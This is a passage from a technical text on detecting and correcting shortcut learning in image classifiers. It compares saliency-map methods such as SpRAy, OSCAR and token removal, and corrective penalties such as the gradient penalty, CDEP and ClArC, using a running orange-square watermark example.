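Only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the network that relied on a cue, and they did so only when warned. The SmoothGrad maps may have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But the SmoothGrad group's rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning did not lower it further.

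TCAV probably has an advantage because it attaches a score to a named concept, so a warned participant can look for the tag in a list. Someone looking at a map has to recognise a shape among bright pixels and then decide whether it should matter. The group that saw influential training images gave every network a 3, which suggests that the images made people less certain without helping them tell good networks from bad.

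### Sorting maps into clusters

It is easy to miss a cue that appears in only a few images when looking at maps one at a time, and nobody can study thousands of maps by hand. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from the horse study of Lapuschkin and colleagues, automates the first stage. It makes a map for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks each map to a coarse grid, and groups the maps by spectral clustering. This method links each map to those most like it, then divides the network where the links are sparse. A person then inspects a few examples from each cluster and judges whether the bright region should matter.

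On the horse photographs, this produced the clusters centred on the source tag. The program needed no prior information about source tags, and the researchers only had to recognise that a bright lower corner was strange in a cluster of maps for the class "horse".

SpRAy works best if the cue stays in one place. Suppose that each map has a single bright cell with a value of 1. The distance between two maps is 0 if they have the same bright cell and √2, or about 1.41, if their bright cells are in different corners. Two maps with different bright corners are therefore farther from each other than from a completely dark map, which is at a distance of 1 from each. A watermark that moves between corners would therefore probably produce several clusters instead of one, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. The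 orange square is always in the lower left corner, so it is close to the ideal case.

### Adding up attribution by named parts

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by grouping pixels according to what they show. A segmentation program divides each image into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part, their method averages the values of the saliency map:

*ā*ᵢ = (1/*Z*ᵢ) Σ *A*(*x*, *y*), over the pixels of part *i*

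where *A*(*x*, *y*) is the map's value at a pixel and *Z*ᵢ is the number of pixels in the part. The method then takes the absolute value of the average, so positive and negative pixels within a part can cancel. The result for one image is a Segment Attribution Table, which lists the parts in order of importance. Averaging the tables over many images shows which parts matter most to the classifier overall.

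A rare cue's average attribution depends heavily on how images without it are counted. In one of their examples, the average was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves, with each part averaged only over the images that contain it. If a missing part counted as zero instead, and only 5 per cent of the images had a watermark, its average would fall to about 0.0007. It would then rank below the hooves if those were visible in every image.

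Their main test used photographs of horses and zebras from ImageNet. They put watermarks with varying text in a random corner of some zebra pictures, trained a separate network for each of several proportions of watermarked zebras, and made tables from zebra pictures that all had watermarks. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15 per cent of the training zebras had one. Accuracy on photographs without watermarks stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, accuracy on marked and unmarked photographs still differed by only 3.6 points. When every training zebra had a watermark, the network classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

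The table therefore revealed the watermark before accuracy would have caused concern. The watermark's visibility cannot explain its rise in the ranking, because the test photographs stayed the same while the training data changed. However, the results cover one network for each proportion, so some of the difference could be chance.

Hinns and Martens also gave the segmentation program part of the answer, since "watermark" was one of the twelve names they told it to look for. The program can choose its own segments, but this test did not show whether it would have picked out the watermark unprompted. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation programs on images with planted cues. The programs isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

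Another experiment used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, in which the background nearly always matched the activity. When a network was trained on more varied photographs, the person became more important and backgrounds such as rock and water generally became less important. But even in that network, the person was often not the most important part, and it is hard to tell from a table alone how important the person should be.

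### Comparing maps with those of a reference network

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, address the lack of a standard for comparison by training two more networks. Their method, OSCAR, checks whether a network relies on a known attribute, such as a patient's sex. One of the extra networks learns the same task from data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and serves as the reference. The other learns to predict the attribute.

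OSCAR makes maps for all three networks on the same test images and divides each image into regions, such as the squares of a grid. For each network, it ranks the regions within each image by average attribution, then takes each region's median rank across the images to get a single ranking. If the audited network relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts the attribute.

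Some resemblance is inevitable, because all three networks may pay attention to the middle of a face. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which measures the similarity that remains after subtracting what the reference network can explain:

*r*(audited, attribute | reference) = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the audited and attribute networks' rankings, and *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are their respective correlations with the reference. Suppose *r*₁₃ is 0.6 and *r*₂₃ is 0.5. If *r*₁₂ is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because 0.6 × 0.5 accounts for all the similarity. If *r*₁₂ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

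The researchers tested OSCAR on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the portraits, the audited network learned to predict hair colour from 10,000 images. Only 25 of these showed blond men and 25 showed women without blond hair, so gender was an almost perfect shortcut. Partial correlations across the three collections ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for the portraits.

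This decline is better evidence than the high values, because it shows that the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut. The measure also seems to distinguish using an attribute from merely detecting it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the hair-colour networks' internal features, and it did almost as well for the network trained on balanced portraits as for the one with the shortcut. The balanced network still detected gender but apparently relied on it much less.

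OSCAR needs a label for the attribute on every training image, and images in which the same region shows roughly the same thing, as in portraits or scans. It can help locate a cue that people cannot see, such as the signs of sex in a chest X-ray, but someone has to suspect the attribute first. The engineer has no label for the orange square, but she may have records of who took each photograph. If one photographer's pictures have the square, a network trained to recognise that photographer might help her find it.

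A small patch would barely affect the overall correlation. In an ordinary rank correlation over 196 regions, one region can add at most about 0.015, however bright it is. A patch that touched four regions could add about 0.06. Subtracting the reference ranking can increase the patch's share, and OSCAR also maps each region's contribution. Even so, the method seems better suited to cues that cover much of the image.

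### Grouping patterns that occur in only some images

A single ranking for the whole data set can also hide a cue that appears in a minority of images or in several places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, change OSCAR to address this. They use the same three networks but calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. They then break it down by region:

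*c*ᵢ = *z*₁ᵢ × *z*₂ᵢ

where *z*₁ᵢ and *z*₂ᵢ show how far the audited and attribute networks' rankings of region *i* differ from what the reference ranking predicts, in standard deviations. The values of *c*ᵢ add up to the correlation, apart from a constant factor. Their positive values form a map of where the audited network's attention coincides with the attribute.

Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks produces a second map, which shows evidence for the real task. The program joins the two maps for each image and looks for recurring patterns. It can use K-means clustering, which assigns each image to a single group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns. Factorisation is useful if a photograph contains more than one cue.

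The researchers applied the method to convolutional networks and vision transformers on five image collections, including portraits, chest X-rays and skin lesions. They found several patterns within a single collection, and the error rate varied between the groups. An engineer could therefore start by inspecting the groups with the most errors instead of choosing images at random.

The maps are easy to misread, as the paper acknowledges. If both networks rank a region much higher than the reference predicts, with values of 1.5 each, the product is 2.25. It is also 2.25 if both rank the region much lower, with values of −1.5 each. A bright corner can therefore mean that both networks use the corner more than the reference predicts or that both use it less. The method also needs a reference network and labels for the attribute, so it can find unknown places where a suspected attribute has an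 effect, but it cannot identify an attribute that nobody thought to record.

### Removing one tile at a time

Vision transformers allow another approach. They process each tile of an image as a separate item, called a token, so a program can leave a tile out instead of painting over it. This avoids a common problem with occlusion, in which the covering itself affects the classification. In one demonstration, a convolutional network classified a partly covered corgi as a doormat and a partly covered hen as a spotlight, while transformers that skipped the covered tiles still recognised the animals.

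Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to make an importance map. A 224 by 224 image has 196 tiles. Their program runs the network once with all of them and then once without each tile in turn:

Δₖ = *ŷ* − *ŷ*₋ₖ

Here *ŷ* is the predicted probability of the correct class, and *ŷ*₋ₖ is the same probability without tile *k*. To pick out suspicious images, the program divides the largest Δ outside a box around the object by the largest Δ inside the box. A ratio above 1 means the most influential tile is outside the box.

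Kang and colleagues applied the method to 38,775 ImageNet photographs with three transformers of the same design. On the photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained in the ordinary way, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two that had first learned from unlabelled images. In some of the photographs with high ratios, the most influential tiles lay over a watermark. The method requires someone to draw the boxes, but it doesn't require a list of watermarks in advance.

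A high ratio does not always indicate a shortcut. Among photographs the ordinary network classified correctly, "space bar" had the highest average ratio, at 4.99, followed by "puck" and "ping-pong ball". A space bar is hard to recognise without the keyboard around it, and the box covers only the bar. The researchers also found errors in the boxes and acknowledge that they have not validated the ratio against known spurious cues.

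The ratio can also be high when no tile matters much. If removing the most influential tile outside the box lowers the probability by 0.002, and removing the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.001, the ratio is 2. The engineer should therefore look at the size of the effects as well as the ratio.

Removing one tile at a time can miss a cue that spreads over several tiles, as can Google PAIR's occlusion test with small boxes. The orange square may touch four tiles, and the network may still recognise it from any three of them.

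Hiding the tile that the new method identified as most important lowered the ordinary network's probability for the correct class by 0.06 on average, against 0.02 for Grad-CAM's choice. With 20 tiles hidden, the drops were 0.20 and 0.11. This comparison favours the new method because it measures the effect of removing tiles, which is how that method chooses them.

### Does combining maps remove false alarms?

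Averaging 100 maps cuts random speckles to a tenth of their size if the speckles in different maps are independent, but it does not reduce an error that occurs in every map. In Clark and colleagues' study, maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that made little use of it, and averaging more of those maps would not have dimmed the highlight.

SpRAy could therefore group the maps of photographs with such a watermark into a cluster, because they would all have the same bright region whether or not the classifier used it. A Segment Attribution Table might also rank the watermark highly, unless positive and negative values within it cancelled out. The repetition would make the false alarm more persuasive, since an engineer might reasonably trust a pattern more when it appears in hundreds of maps than when it appears in one.

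A reference network can remove some of these errors. If the watermark is bright in the maps from the audited, attribute and reference networks, OSCAR's subtraction treats that brightness as shared. Averaging helps because a small but consistent difference between two networks is easier to detect over many images. For example, the gap in brightness between Clark and colleagues' confounded and balanced networks was too small to notice on one map but measurable over thousands. To train a balanced network, however, someone has to know what to balance.

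Leaving out tiles avoids this kind of false alarm without a reference network, because a visible tile that doesn't affect the prediction gets a value of zero. The method can still flag legitimate context, such as the keyboard around the space bar.

Cues that the individual maps don't mark, such as a blurred background, are harder to recover, because a cluster or table made from those maps is unlikely to mark them either. The engineer with the dog-and-cat classifier has better prospects, since the orange square is compact, common and always in the same corner. SpRAy would probably give her a cluster of dog photographs whose maps are bright in the lower left corner. She could then look at the photographs, notice the square, and paste it onto some cats to find out whether the classifier relies on it.

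## Does training the map away from the patch cure the classifier?

Once the engineer knows that her classifier relies on the orange square, she can mark the square in her training photographs and penalise the network whenever an attribution method highlights it. If the map measures reliance, a network whose map is dark at the square should no longer depend on it. The repair therefore also tests the attribution method, which fails if the map goes dark but the square still changes the network's answer, or if the network stops relying on the square but the map still highlights it.

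### A penalty on the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty of this kind to the usual loss:

loss = −Σₙ log *P*ₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log *P*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is cross-entropy. In the second, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if someone has marked pixel *i* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term penalises only the slopes in the marked region. *P*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty. The third term is a common penalty on large weights θ.

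Using the logarithm of the probability keeps the penalty from fading when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the penalised slope is the slope of (dog score − cat score) multiplied by (1 − 2*P*), where *P* is the probability of a dog. If the toy model gives the photograph with the patch a 99.2 per cent probability of a dog, the slope of the probability at the patch is only 0.03, but the penalised slope is −3.9.

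Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey swatch of four by four pixels in a random corner. In the training images, the swatch's brightness was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 had a white swatch and a 9 a dark grey one. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images, compared with 96 per cent for a network of the same design on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the swatches and penalised the gradient there, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

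Marking every image may not be necessary. In a simpler experiment with tiny coloured grids, either of two rules could classify every image, and the network always learned the same one. Penalising the network for using that rule's pixels made it switch to the other rule, but this required about 1,000 marked images, or 5 per cent of the data. Fifty were enough when every training step included some of them.

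Choosing λ₁ is difficult because the engineer's held-out photographs contain the squares too. A network that stopped relying on the square could score worse on them, so choosing λ₁ by held-out score might lead the engineer to apply no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. When λ₁ was far above that level, their network did no better than guessing.

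### How the patch can survive the penalty

In the linear toy model, the slope at the patch is also the patch's effect, so reducing one reduces the other. A real network can separate them, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the engineer wants to remove a contribution. Suppose the patch adds this amount to the dog score:

10 max(0, *p* − 0.3) − 10 max(0, *p* − 0.7)

The sum is 0 until *p* reaches 0.3, rises to 4 at *p* = 0.7, and then stays there. Every training photograph has either no patch (*p* = 0) or a complete one (*p* = 1), and the slope is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero on the whole training set, although inserting the patch still adds 4 to the score. Two ReLUs can produce this shape, and minimising the loss favours it because the classifier can still use the patch without incurring a penalty.

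If the slopes at the patch's pixels were zero all along the path from the photograph without the patch to the one with it, the patch would have no effect on the score, by the completeness property of integrated gradients. But the penalty controls the slopes only at the two ends of that path, so the score can still change in between. Decoy MNIST may be less prone to this problem, because its swatches have ten shades and the score would need a separate step between each pair.

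In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) object more generally that adding a term to the loss does not guarantee a correction. They cite research showing that someone can manipulate a network so that its maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. That research does not show how often ordinary training produces such a network.

### Penalising the contribution instead

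A penalty on the patch's contribution avoids the problem of flat slopes. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, developed one called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of pixels forward through the network and splits each class score into two parts:

score = β + γ

Here β is the part that the method attributes to the group, and γ is everything else. CDEP adds λ Σ |β − target| to the loss, with a target of zero for a patch that should not matter. Because the method computes β in the forward pass, training does not need the gradient of a gradient, which saves memory and time. However, the method has to divide effects that the patch and the rest of the image produce together, and the penalty does not apply to any part of them that it counts in γ.

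The table compares the two penalties on artificial cues by the percentage of test images classified correctly. Rieger and colleagues ran the two tests on digits, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports the test on clothing.

| Training cue | No penalty | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey swatch beside a digit | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Colour of the digit itself | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
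| Grey swatch beside clothing | 58.3 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

Both penalties work well when the swatch is beside a digit. On clothing images, the gradient penalty restores accuracy to the 89.1 per cent that a network reached on data without swatches, while CDEP recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

The coloured digits are harder because the cue covers the same pixels as the digit, so nobody can mark one without the other. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to penalise the contributions of individual pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but most answers were still wrong.

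They also tried CDEP on the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions. A program found the patches by dividing each image into segments and picking out the ones whose colour was very different from light skin. The researchers then trained the final layers of a pretrained VGG16 network. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one.

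| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, and Grad-CAM maps of its network gave the patches less weight. But these scores are weak evidence that the network stopped using the patch. No malignant lesion in the collection has a patch, so relying on patches doesn't lower a network's score on either test set, and the ordinary network scores almost the same as the one trained without patches. Detecting that reliance would take an insertion test like the one by Nauta and colleagues.

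The poor result for the gradient penalty may reflect the training set-up. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, by contrast, neither penalty changed accuracy on skin lesions by more than 1.2 points, with or without patches in the test images.

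### When the map improves and the classifier does not

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with several corrections. They measured how well each network performed on data with a reversed correlation and how much its maps overlapped (IOU) with the region an expert would use, then compared the two.

Their artificial images contained one or two crosses, which determined the class, and a small box in a lower corner. The box's side also indicated the class in training, but the sides were swapped in the test images. Ordinary networks ranked the test images exactly backwards. Two gradient penalties moved the maps off the box and stopped the networks from following it, although training was unstable and the networks never reached the best score. Across the experiment, better maps went with better performance.

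One exception was a group of networks trained on images in which the researchers had shuffled every pixel outside the crosses. These networks had no chance to learn the box, and they performed well on the intact test images, but their maps still highlighted it. Anyone judging these networks by their maps would have wrongly concluded that they were faulty.

On chest X-rays, the link between map and performance was much weaker. One task was detecting an enlarged heart, and 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from the same one of two hospital collections. The other was detecting pneumonia, and 90 per cent of the sick patients had X-rays taken from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns. The table gives ranking scores, where 0.5 is what guessing would score, and the overlap of integrated gradients maps with the expert region, averaged over ten runs.

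| Training | Heart: score | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: score | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, on data without the correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

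GradMask penalises how steeply the difference between the two class scores changes with the pixels outside the expert region. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for an intact image and for a copy with those outside pixels shuffled.

ActDiff's map quality did not track its performance on either task. On the heart task, its maps matched the expert region better than those of networks trained without the correlation, but its score was only 0.03 above ordinary training and far below 0.93. On pneumonia, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap of its maps fell. Viviano and colleagues say they now doubt whether saliency maps can be used to diagnose a network that has learned the wrong features.

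This evidence counts less against training the map when the cue is a coloured patch than when it is one of the X-ray cues. A hospital's equipment or the direction of the X-ray can change the whole picture, including the heart and lungs, so a network can rely on the right region and still use the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections cannot remove a cue inside the expert region. They also used small samples and strong reversals. The orange square stays outside the dog, as the box stayed outside the crosses in the test where the map was a better guide.

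### Removing the patch's direction

Anders and colleagues change what the later layers of the network receive instead of changing the map. Their approach, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), starts with two groups of images from the same class, one with the patch and one without. The network turns each image into a list of internal activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using those activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, *v*, represents the patch.

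The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts this step between two layers:

*h′* = *h* − *v*(*v* · (*h* − *z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for an image, *z* is the average list for images without the patch, and *v* has length 1. The step sets the amount of the patch's direction in every image to the average for unpatched images, and it requires no retraining.

Suppose the activations are *a* and *p* from the toy model. The engineer's photograph has *h* = (0.8, 1), and the average for unpatched dogs is *z* = (0.8, 0). If the estimated direction is (0, 1), the step sets *p* to zero and the score falls from 4.8 to 0.8, as it should.

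The result depends on estimating the direction *v* correctly. If *v* were (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the patch with the animal, the patched dog would still score 1.76. An unpatched cat with *h* = (0, 0) would score 1.82, more than twice the 0.8 of an unpatched dog. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the network encodes everything else at right angles to the patch.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the patch, or its direction, to images of other classes and continues training. The patch is then no longer tied to one class, so the network has to find other features. Anders and colleagues note that adding an opaque watermark is easier than removing one, because removal requires guessing what was underneath. Nauta and colleagues pursued the same goal by retraining on images with the patches painted out.

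### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods in 2026 under deliberately difficult conditions. Most of their data sets had only 800 images for training and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the symmetric versions, 98 per cent of the images in each class had its usual cue, which left eight training images and two validation images per class without it. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was strongly linked with the cue, and the other was evenly split.

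They trained one ResNet-18 network from random weights on each data set and then tried to correct it with five methods:

- **DFR** retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every combination of class and cue.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to the combinations on which the network does worst.
- **P-ClArC** projects out the cue's direction.
- **RR-ClArC** penalises the slope of the scores along that direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalised slopes at marked pixels.
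- **CFKD** makes small, realistic changes to each image until the prediction flips. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its old label.

The next table gives test accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a network that used only the cue would score 50 per cent.

| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
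|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Same, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile; watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Same, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Same, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
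| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Same, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The smile task is closest to the coloured patch. Every portrait had a watermark in the lower right corner, and it was usually bolder on smiling faces. In the symmetric version, the uncorrected network had learned almost nothing but the watermark. CFKD raised its average accuracy to 79.6 per cent, but accuracy on the worst combination of expression and watermark was only 51.2 per cent. RR-ClArC reached an average of 68.7 per cent and a worst-combination accuracy of 32.6 per cent. Some of these errors may come from the difficulty of learning smiles from 800 portraits, but the large gaps between combinations suggest that the networks still used the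 watermark.

CFKD came first on six of the nine data sets, but unlike the other methods it had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. DFR normally uses separate data for its balanced set, but here it had to reuse the training images. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD did not raise the average and made the worst combination worse.

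The other four methods need to know which images have the cue. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which sorts maps into clusters, but SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. On the symmetric smile task, RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent with these labels. Errors in the maps can therefore affect a correction that is not designed to change them.

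Small differences in the table mean little. An exceptional group has only two validation images, so one changed prediction there moves the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. The choice of settings therefore depended partly on luck. The study tested neither CDEP nor the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues.

### What should count as a cure

A dark map is weak evidence of a cure if training penalised that same map, because the training was designed to darken it. The engineer should run the insertion test on new photographs, before and after the correction. She should also check accuracy on photographs without squares, because a network that always answers "cat" would pass the insertion test, since no square could change its answer to "dog". If the correction involved pasting squares into training images, she should vary the square's shade and position in the test, in case the network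 has learned to ignore only the exact square used in training.

Suppose that, before the correction, pasting the square onto 1,000 photographs of cats changes the network's answer from "cat" to "dog" in 700 of them. After the correction, the square changes only 30 answers, close to the 25 changed by pasting on a piece of ordinary background, and the network still recognises unpatched dogs and cats as well as before. The correction has then worked for this square, even if the map is still bright in the corner. It has failed if the square still changes 600 answers, even if that corner is now dark.
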